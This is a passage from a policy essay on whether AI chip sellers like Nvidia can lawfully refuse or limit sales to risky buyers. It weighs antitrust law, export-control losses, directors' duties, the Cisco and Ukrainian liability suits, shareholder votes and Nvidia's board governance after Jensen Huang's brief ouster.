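Sellers could warn one another about suspicious buyers, but they seldom do. Hund and Seward (2008), in *Broadening Industry Governance to Include Nonproliferation*, interviewed makers of dual-use equipment and found that concern about trade secrets discouraged such warnings. Managers at Leybold, whose charter went further than the law, told them that another company always supplied what Leybold had refused to sell. Hund and Seward suggest that an independent organisation could collect reports of suspicious buyers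 and keep the companies' details confidential.

The government could also attach conditions to its spending, as it has with synthetic DNA. Chinese buyers don't depend on American research grants, but the large American cloud companies want federal contracts. Washington could give those contracts only to companies that screen all their cloud customers, including those in other countries.

An agreement that covered 80% of supply would probably achieve more for chips than it has for DNA. A terrorist needs only one careless DNA maker to fill one small order, but a developer that wants 50,000 chips would struggle to get them from the small sellers outside the agreement.

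### When rivals may not refuse together

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) makes a joint refusal much riskier than a decision by one company. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court confirmed that a company acting alone may generally choose its customers, provided it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Nvidia and AMD are therefore probably safe if each decides separately to refuse a laboratory, but they may be breaking the law if they agree with each other to refuse it.

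A good motive may not protect chip makers from antitrust law if they agree with rivals to limit sales. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copied designs. The guild said it was preventing a wrong, but the court would not let private companies enforce their own rules through a boycott. In 1978, the court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low prices led to unsafe buildings, but the judges refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for public safety.

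Judges now automatically condemn a joint refusal to deal mainly when it is meant to hurt a competitor. Otherwise, they weigh its effects on competition. Chip makers could argue that shared checks on customers make it easier for honest buyers to deal with several sellers. They probably couldn't defend a boycott by arguing that it slows an arms race, because that is not a benefit to competition.

An agreement to slow everyone down would be even harder to defend than one to refuse particular buyers. If the leading chip makers agreed to sell half as many chips, prices would rise and they might earn more than before. A court would have trouble telling such an agreement from a cartel, which also limits supply to raise prices.

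Under a 1982 law, many agreements that affect only exports are exempt from the Sherman Act, so a joint refusal to supply China might be exempt too. But the exemption doesn't cover agreements that directly harm American markets or other American exporters, and a server maker that lost its Chinese orders could claim such harm. Other countries' laws would also apply. China's anti-monopoly law forbids joint boycotts by competitors, and Chinese authorities have already accused Nvidia of breaking that law in other ways.

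Rivals can cooperate more safely in three ways:

- **Standards:** Companies can agree on how to verify a chip's location or examine a buyer's ownership, while each decides for itself whom to supply. The standard must not be a disguise for a boycott. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a maker of plastic electrical conduit sue a steel conduit company that had packed a standards meeting to keep plastic out of an electrical code.
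- **Government sponsorship:** An official body can collect warnings and decide which to pass on. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recommends an intermediary of this kind for AI developers, because sharing safety information directly could break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act goes further, by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out an agreement that the government has approved and supervised. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. They might find it harder to justify using it to restrict sales.
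- **Statute:** Congress can require every seller to refuse certain buyers, or permit sellers to coordinate. Companies may lobby for such a law together, even if it would hurt a competitor, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961.

Nvidia and AMD could therefore lawfully ask Congress together for a sales limit that they might not be allowed to agree on privately.

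### Which route suits which decision

| | Acting alone | Agreeing with rivals | Asking for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks | Often years; the nuclear code took three | Officials can act overnight, as they did with the A100; Congress can take years |
| Coverage | One company's products | Members only | Every seller within the country's legal reach, but not Huawei |
| Durability | Until the company changes its mind | Until members leave or the organiser stops | A statute lasts until Congress changes it; officials reversed the H20 restriction in three months |
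| Accountability | Mainly to the company's owners | To other members, if they check one another | To voters, legislators and sometimes courts |

A seller should act alone when it has urgent information that others lack. If a neocloud refuses to open its boxes for an inspector, Nvidia should stop the next shipment without waiting for AMD or Congress. Common standards suit the routine work of identifying owners and locating chips, where sellers can cooperate without agreeing on whom to refuse.

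Governments should decide which countries can buy chips and how many chips can be sold in total. These decisions affect too many people for one company to make, and rivals could easily defeat a company's limit or break the law by joining it. American law can't bind Huawei. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign DNA makers to adopt American screening rules so they can keep selling in the United States, but Huawei sells no AI chips there and would have little to lose by ignoring American rules. A limit that covered Huawei would therefore need Beijing's agreement.

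A company that wants a law can follow its proposed limit while Congress debates and say when it will review that decision. Microsoft did something similar when it refused to sell facial recognition to American police until Congress regulated the technology. A chip maker could promise, for example, to keep its newest chips out of a country for 12 months while it asks Congress for a permanent rule. It would lose sales to rivals, but legislators would have more reason to believe it wanted the law.

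## Weighing the cost, the law and who in the company decides

A promise to keep new chips out of a country for 12 months costs money that belongs to shareholders. Before directors make such a promise, they need a rough idea of how much it would cost and how much the law lets them give up.

### What China has cost Nvidia

After the US government required licences for the H20, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended in April 2025 for H20s it could no longer sell and parts it had already agreed to buy. The charge was $1 billion less than Nvidia had first expected, because the company could reuse some of the materials. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

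Beijing's import limits have also cost Nvidia money. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reports that the company took a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the first half of the current financial year, when Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all the chips its licences covered.

| Loss | Amount | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|
| H20 stock and parts, 2025 | $4.5 billion | Washington |
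| H200 charge, first half of 2026 | $0.4 billion | Probably Beijing |
| Licensed sales that Nvidia halted in November 2026 | At most about $2.4 billion of revenue a quarter | Nvidia, at least formally |

Only the last row could show the cost of voluntary restraint, and Beijing might have blocked some of those sales anyway. The H20 charge was large because the rule changed overnight and Nvidia had designed the chip for a single market. A company that chooses to leave a market can stop ordering parts several months before it stops selling. Even so, the charge now looks small compared with Nvidia's net profit, which was $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, or about $5 billion a week.

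### The $50 billion market

Huang usually gives a much larger figure for what Nvidia is missing. In May 2025 he valued China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry", according to EconoTimes. That August he said he expected it to grow about 50% a year.

Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion in the first three quarters of this year, and it forecasts $130 billion for the fourth, for a total of about $424 billion. Huang's original estimate of the market, $50 billion, would be 12% of that. If the market has grown as he expected, it is now worth $75 billion, or 18%.

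The opportunity in these figures depends on Washington letting Nvidia sell competitive chips and Beijing letting companies buy them, and neither government has fully cooperated. H20 sales were about $50 million for the quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of a November 2025 earnings call. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 shipments to China-based customers made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue. Even at the following quarter's higher rate, licensed sales would bring in less than $10 billion a year.

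Nvidia no longer seems to count on sales to China. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company said it had stopped shipping there and, on the same call, raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75%. The extra five percentage points come to about $21 billion, more than twice the yearly value of the halted sales.

### Selling refused chips to someone else

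The cost of a refusal depends mostly on whether another customer wants the chips. In August 2026, Nvidia said that demand was growing by 100% while it expected revenue to grow by 70% (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). If demand is growing faster than supply, Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips it refuses to sell in China.

Suppose a company refuses orders worth $R$, earns a gross margin of $m$, and can sell a share $f$ of the chips elsewhere at the same price. If it has not yet made them, it loses:

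$$\text{lost gross profit} = mR(1-f)$$

If it has already made the chips, it has also spent the money to manufacture them, so it loses the full price of each one it can't sell, or $R(1-f)$. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%. For refused orders worth $10 billion, the loss would be:

| Share sold elsewhere | Loss if the chips are not yet made | Loss if the chips are already made |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.5 billion | $10 billion |
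| 50% | $3.75 billion | $5 billion |
| 80% | $1.5 billion | $2 billion |
| All | Nothing | Nothing |

Restraint is therefore cheapest when a company announces it early and applies it to a standard product. Nvidia found another buyer even for some of its H20 chips, selling about $650 million worth to a customer outside China in mid-2025.

But a shortage can end quickly. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If American developers cut their orders, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for parts, and Chinese buyers might be the best customers left. A policy of restraint that costs nothing in 2026 could become very expensive in a slump, when shareholders would press hardest for the company to drop it.

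### How much profit directors may sacrifice

Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts a company's affairs under the direction of its board, as Kahl (2026) points out in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, judges won't ask whether the decision was wise.

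A 1968 Illinois case about the Chicago Cubs shows how far this deference can go. A shareholder complained that the baseball club was losing money because it refused to install lights for night games. The club's president apparently thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the suit because the shareholder had not shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. It added that a decline in the neighbourhood might eventually hurt the club.

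The law limits how far directors can put other goals ahead of shareholders' returns. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford to pay a large dividend after Henry Ford said he wanted to spend the company's profits on spreading the benefits of industry, but it refused to stop him from building a new factory. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, who had adopted a takeover defence to protect its community spirit from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge said directors of a for-profit company can't openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders.

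Nvidia's directors could therefore safely refuse Chinese buyers if they honestly believed that this would protect the company from prosecution, keep American customers loyal, or avoid a harsher law. Their legal position would be weaker if they announced that shareholders would lose money permanently and that this didn't matter. While chips are scarce, refusing costs the company almost nothing, so the directors have little need to say that.

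But the rule also encourages directors who act from conscience to give commercial reasons, so outsiders have trouble telling restraint from ordinary business decisions.

A company that wants more freedom can become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one. Nvidia's shareholders could vote to convert the company, but they have little reason to while they expect 75% growth.

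### The duty to look for violations

Directors have less freedom when a sale may be illegal. Since a 1996 case involving the health company Caremark, Delaware courts have required boards to try in good faith to set up a system for detecting violations of the law, and to respond to its warnings. A board can't defend an illegal sale by showing that the profit was larger than the fine.

Shareholders rarely win these cases, because they have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness. But in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Export law is about as important to an AI chip maker as food safety was to Blue Bell.

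A board committee on export controls makes it much harder for shareholders to argue that directors had no system for overseeing compliance. But it also produces written warnings. If the committee allowed the next shipment to a customer after learning that the customer wouldn't open its boxes for inspectors, shareholders would have a much stronger case than if nobody had told the board.

The fines can also be large. In 2023 Seagate, a hard drive maker, agreed to pay $300 million for selling to Huawei without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that this was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales.

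This duty mainly concerns breaking the law. In 2009 a Delaware judge declined to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee huge losses on mortgages, because taking business risks is part of a director's job. Nvidia's board would probably not breach the duty by approving a lawful sale to a buyer it had doubts about. Company law seldom requires a seller to restrict its sales more than export law does, but it usually allows the seller to do so.

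### The Cisco case

Victims of a buyer's conduct might give sellers another reason for care by suing them. In the United States, that has become much harder.

In 2011, practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sued Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment. They alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese authorities identify and arrest them, and had therefore aided torture and other abuses. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in US federal courts. One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

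A trial judge dismissed the case, an appeals court revived most of it in 2023, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Six of the nine justices held that courts may not create new grounds for suing under the 1789 law. Eight agreed that the 1991 law covers someone who subjects a person to torture but not someone who helps the torturer. According to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, the only claims that survive under the 1789 law concern piracy, ambassadors and the violation of safe conducts. Selling a chip is unlikely to give rise to any of these claims.

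The Court's majority thought that suits like the one against Cisco interfere with foreign policy and that Congress should decide whether to allow them. The Court did not decide whether Cisco had helped anyone to commit torture. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco, stressed that the company had sold its products to Chinese police lawfully. The lawfulness of the sales matters in court, but it doesn't settle whether Cisco was an accomplice in Gardner's sense.

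The ruling also weakens the bargaining position of future victims. White & Case notes that plaintiffs seldom won such cases in court but sometimes settled for millions of dollars, and suggests that future settlements may be smaller.

Congress can still create this kind of liability, and has done so for some terrorist attacks. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim under that law that Twitter had aided the Islamic State by letting its supporters use the platform, because Twitter had offered them the same service as everyone else. A maker of general-purpose chips could use a similar defence, though less easily if it had examined the buyer and approved the order itself.

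### Ukrainian claims over chips in Russian weapons

Dozens of Ukrainian civilians took a different legal route in December 2025. They filed suits in a Texas state court against Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser over attacks with missiles and drones that contained the three chip makers' products. They allege that the companies were negligent because they did too little to stop middlemen from supplying Russia, despite ample warning. Intel says it stopped shipping to Russia after the 2022 invasion.

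The Cisco ruling doesn't settle these claims, because it interprets two federal laws and the Ukrainians rely on ordinary negligence law. They have to show that the companies owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused their injuries.

Causation may be the hardest part. A negligence claim normally fails if the injury would have happened anyway, so the companies could use the inconsequence argument and say that Russia would have found similar chips elsewhere, or got the same ones through another middleman. Gardner rejects that argument as a moral excuse, but it may still work as a defence in court. The plaintiffs would need evidence about particular chips and how easily Russia could have replaced them.

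An AI chip maker might find the defence harder to use. The chips in a missile can be common parts that distributors sell by the thousand, while an AI server is expensive and goes to a data centre that the maker can ask to inspect. If a court accepted that chip makers owe a duty to the victims of diverted products, it could reasonably expect more from a company better able to trace its products.

### How shareholders have voted

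Shareholders can also ask a company to examine how customers use its products. Most of these proposals are advisory, so a board may ignore one even if a majority of shareholders vote for it.

In 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about its facial recognition software, and they were evidently much more willing to ask for information than to give up sales. A proposal to stop selling the software to governments unless the board concluded that it would not contribute to rights violations received 2.4% of the vote, while a proposal for an independent study of the risks received 27.5%. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, controlled about 16% of the shares, so support among the other shareholders was probably higher.

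In 2023, Texas Instruments' shareholders rejected a milder request for a report on how the company traced misuse of its products. Such a report might have helped the company answer the negligence claims it faced two years later, or it might have given the plaintiffs evidence.

A defeated proposal can still have some influence. Amazon refused to supply American police a year after its shareholder vote, though the killing of George Floyd was a much more obvious cause. But thresholds that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2020 make it difficult to keep bringing one back. A proposal needs 5% of the vote the first time, 15% the second and 25% after that if its supporters want to repeat it soon.

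A proposal that a chip maker publish how many orders it refuses and why is more likely to succeed than a proposal that it leave China. Publishing this information would also give outsiders evidence about the company's motives that tends to stay hidden under company law.

### Nvidia's eleven days without Huang

A chip maker's board has to decide how much control to have over its chief executive, and conflicts of interest are one reason for oversight. An executive with an undisclosed personal tie to someone who has a stake in a sale has a private reason to approve it. The business judgment rule does not protect a director with such a conflict.

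On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. The company also announced a National Security and Export Control Committee. Six days later the board unanimously reinstated Huang. In a statement published by Nvidia, the board said that it was satisfied with his candour and that senior US officials had given it information about national security. A separate committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted him.

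According to President Trump, the attorney general confirmed that officials have nothing to show that Huang broke the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). This is Trump's account of the Justice Department's position, and he had publicly asked for Huang's return the day before. He also urged Nvidia to keep examining its own compliance with export controls. The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC has opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

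Governance experts disagreed about the Nvidia board's decision to rehire Jensen Huang after ousting him. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School thought the board had done its duty to shareholders because the share price rose (Kahn, 2026, *Incompetent or pragmatic?*). Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, who has studied boards for five decades, said he had never seen a weaker one (Tian, 2026, *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*). Experts also said the board had left itself almost powerless to hold Huang to account (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*).

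Fried's test is sensible for judging shareholders' returns, but nearly any legal, profitable sale would pass it. It can't show whether directors could refuse such a sale.

The share price suggests they would struggle. Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday on the day Huang returned. Kahn values the company at $4 trillion, so the gain was around $1 trillion, or about 400 times its latest quarterly sales of licensed chips to China. Directors could easily afford to give up those sales, but they probably couldn't risk a dispute in which Huang threatened to leave. Petrone (2026) argues in *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days* that nobody can refuse a CEO whom nobody can replace.

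### What the new committee can do

The export control committee consists entirely of independent directors and is hiring its own lawyers with national security experience. Nvidia's trade compliance staff report directly to the committee, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The company is also looking for its first chief compliance officer, who will report to a different board committee. If these arrangements work, an employee who discovers a suspicious order can warn directors without going through Huang, who has had as many as 60 people reporting to him.

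The committee's job is to oversee "trade compliance and national security risks". Trade compliance only means obeying the law. National security risks could include lawful sales that might help a foreign army, but Nvidia has not said whether the committee can block such sales. A Chinese analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, told Tao and Chi that the new structure might lead Nvidia to restrict itself and lose its competitive edge. Zhang would dislike that result, and nothing the committee has done so far confirms the prediction.

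The board's independence from management also doesn't make it independent of the White House. Trump told CNBC that he joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang's return. A board may properly ask officials about security risks, but the same administration licenses Nvidia's exports and earns money from H200 sales to China. Directors who owe their solution to the president may therefore find it hard to refuse a sale he wants.

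The halt in H200 shipments may test the committee's independence. Nvidia announced the halt while Huang was away, and on 1 December he again defended selling to China, speaking this time to House investigators. If Nvidia seeks to resume the sales, the committee could show its independence by refusing, or by publishing its reasons for agreeing.

### Dividing the decision inside a company

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, knows more about chips and customers than any outside director, and he can act quickly. But chief executives, like sales departments, are usually judged on growth, so neither should make the final decision on whether to sell to a questionable buyer.

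A compliance officer is better placed to decide individual cases if the officer can stop a shipment, as Leybold's export control office could, and if only the board can dismiss the officer or cut the officer's budget. Delaware courts have held since 2023 that senior officers, like directors, have a duty to report and respond to warning signs in their own area, which gives a compliance officer a legal reason to stand firm.

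An officer who applies the rules shouldn't also have to decide how much profit to give up. The board's committee should set the policy, including which uses the company won't sell for and how much doubt is enough to refuse a sale. The full board should decide whether to stop supplying a whole country, since that could cost billions of dollars and affect relations between governments. A director or executive with a personal tie to a buyer should take no part in the decision.

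Employees can also force a decision that management would rather avoid. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025. A protest can change a policy within months, but the employees who protested may leave, and managers can later reverse the policy without consulting staff.

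A board could make a policy last longer by requiring a published explanation and a second vote by its independent directors before anyone loosens it. Nvidia's unanimous vote to reinstate Huang suggests that this would not stop a determined board, but the directors would at least have to explain what had changed.
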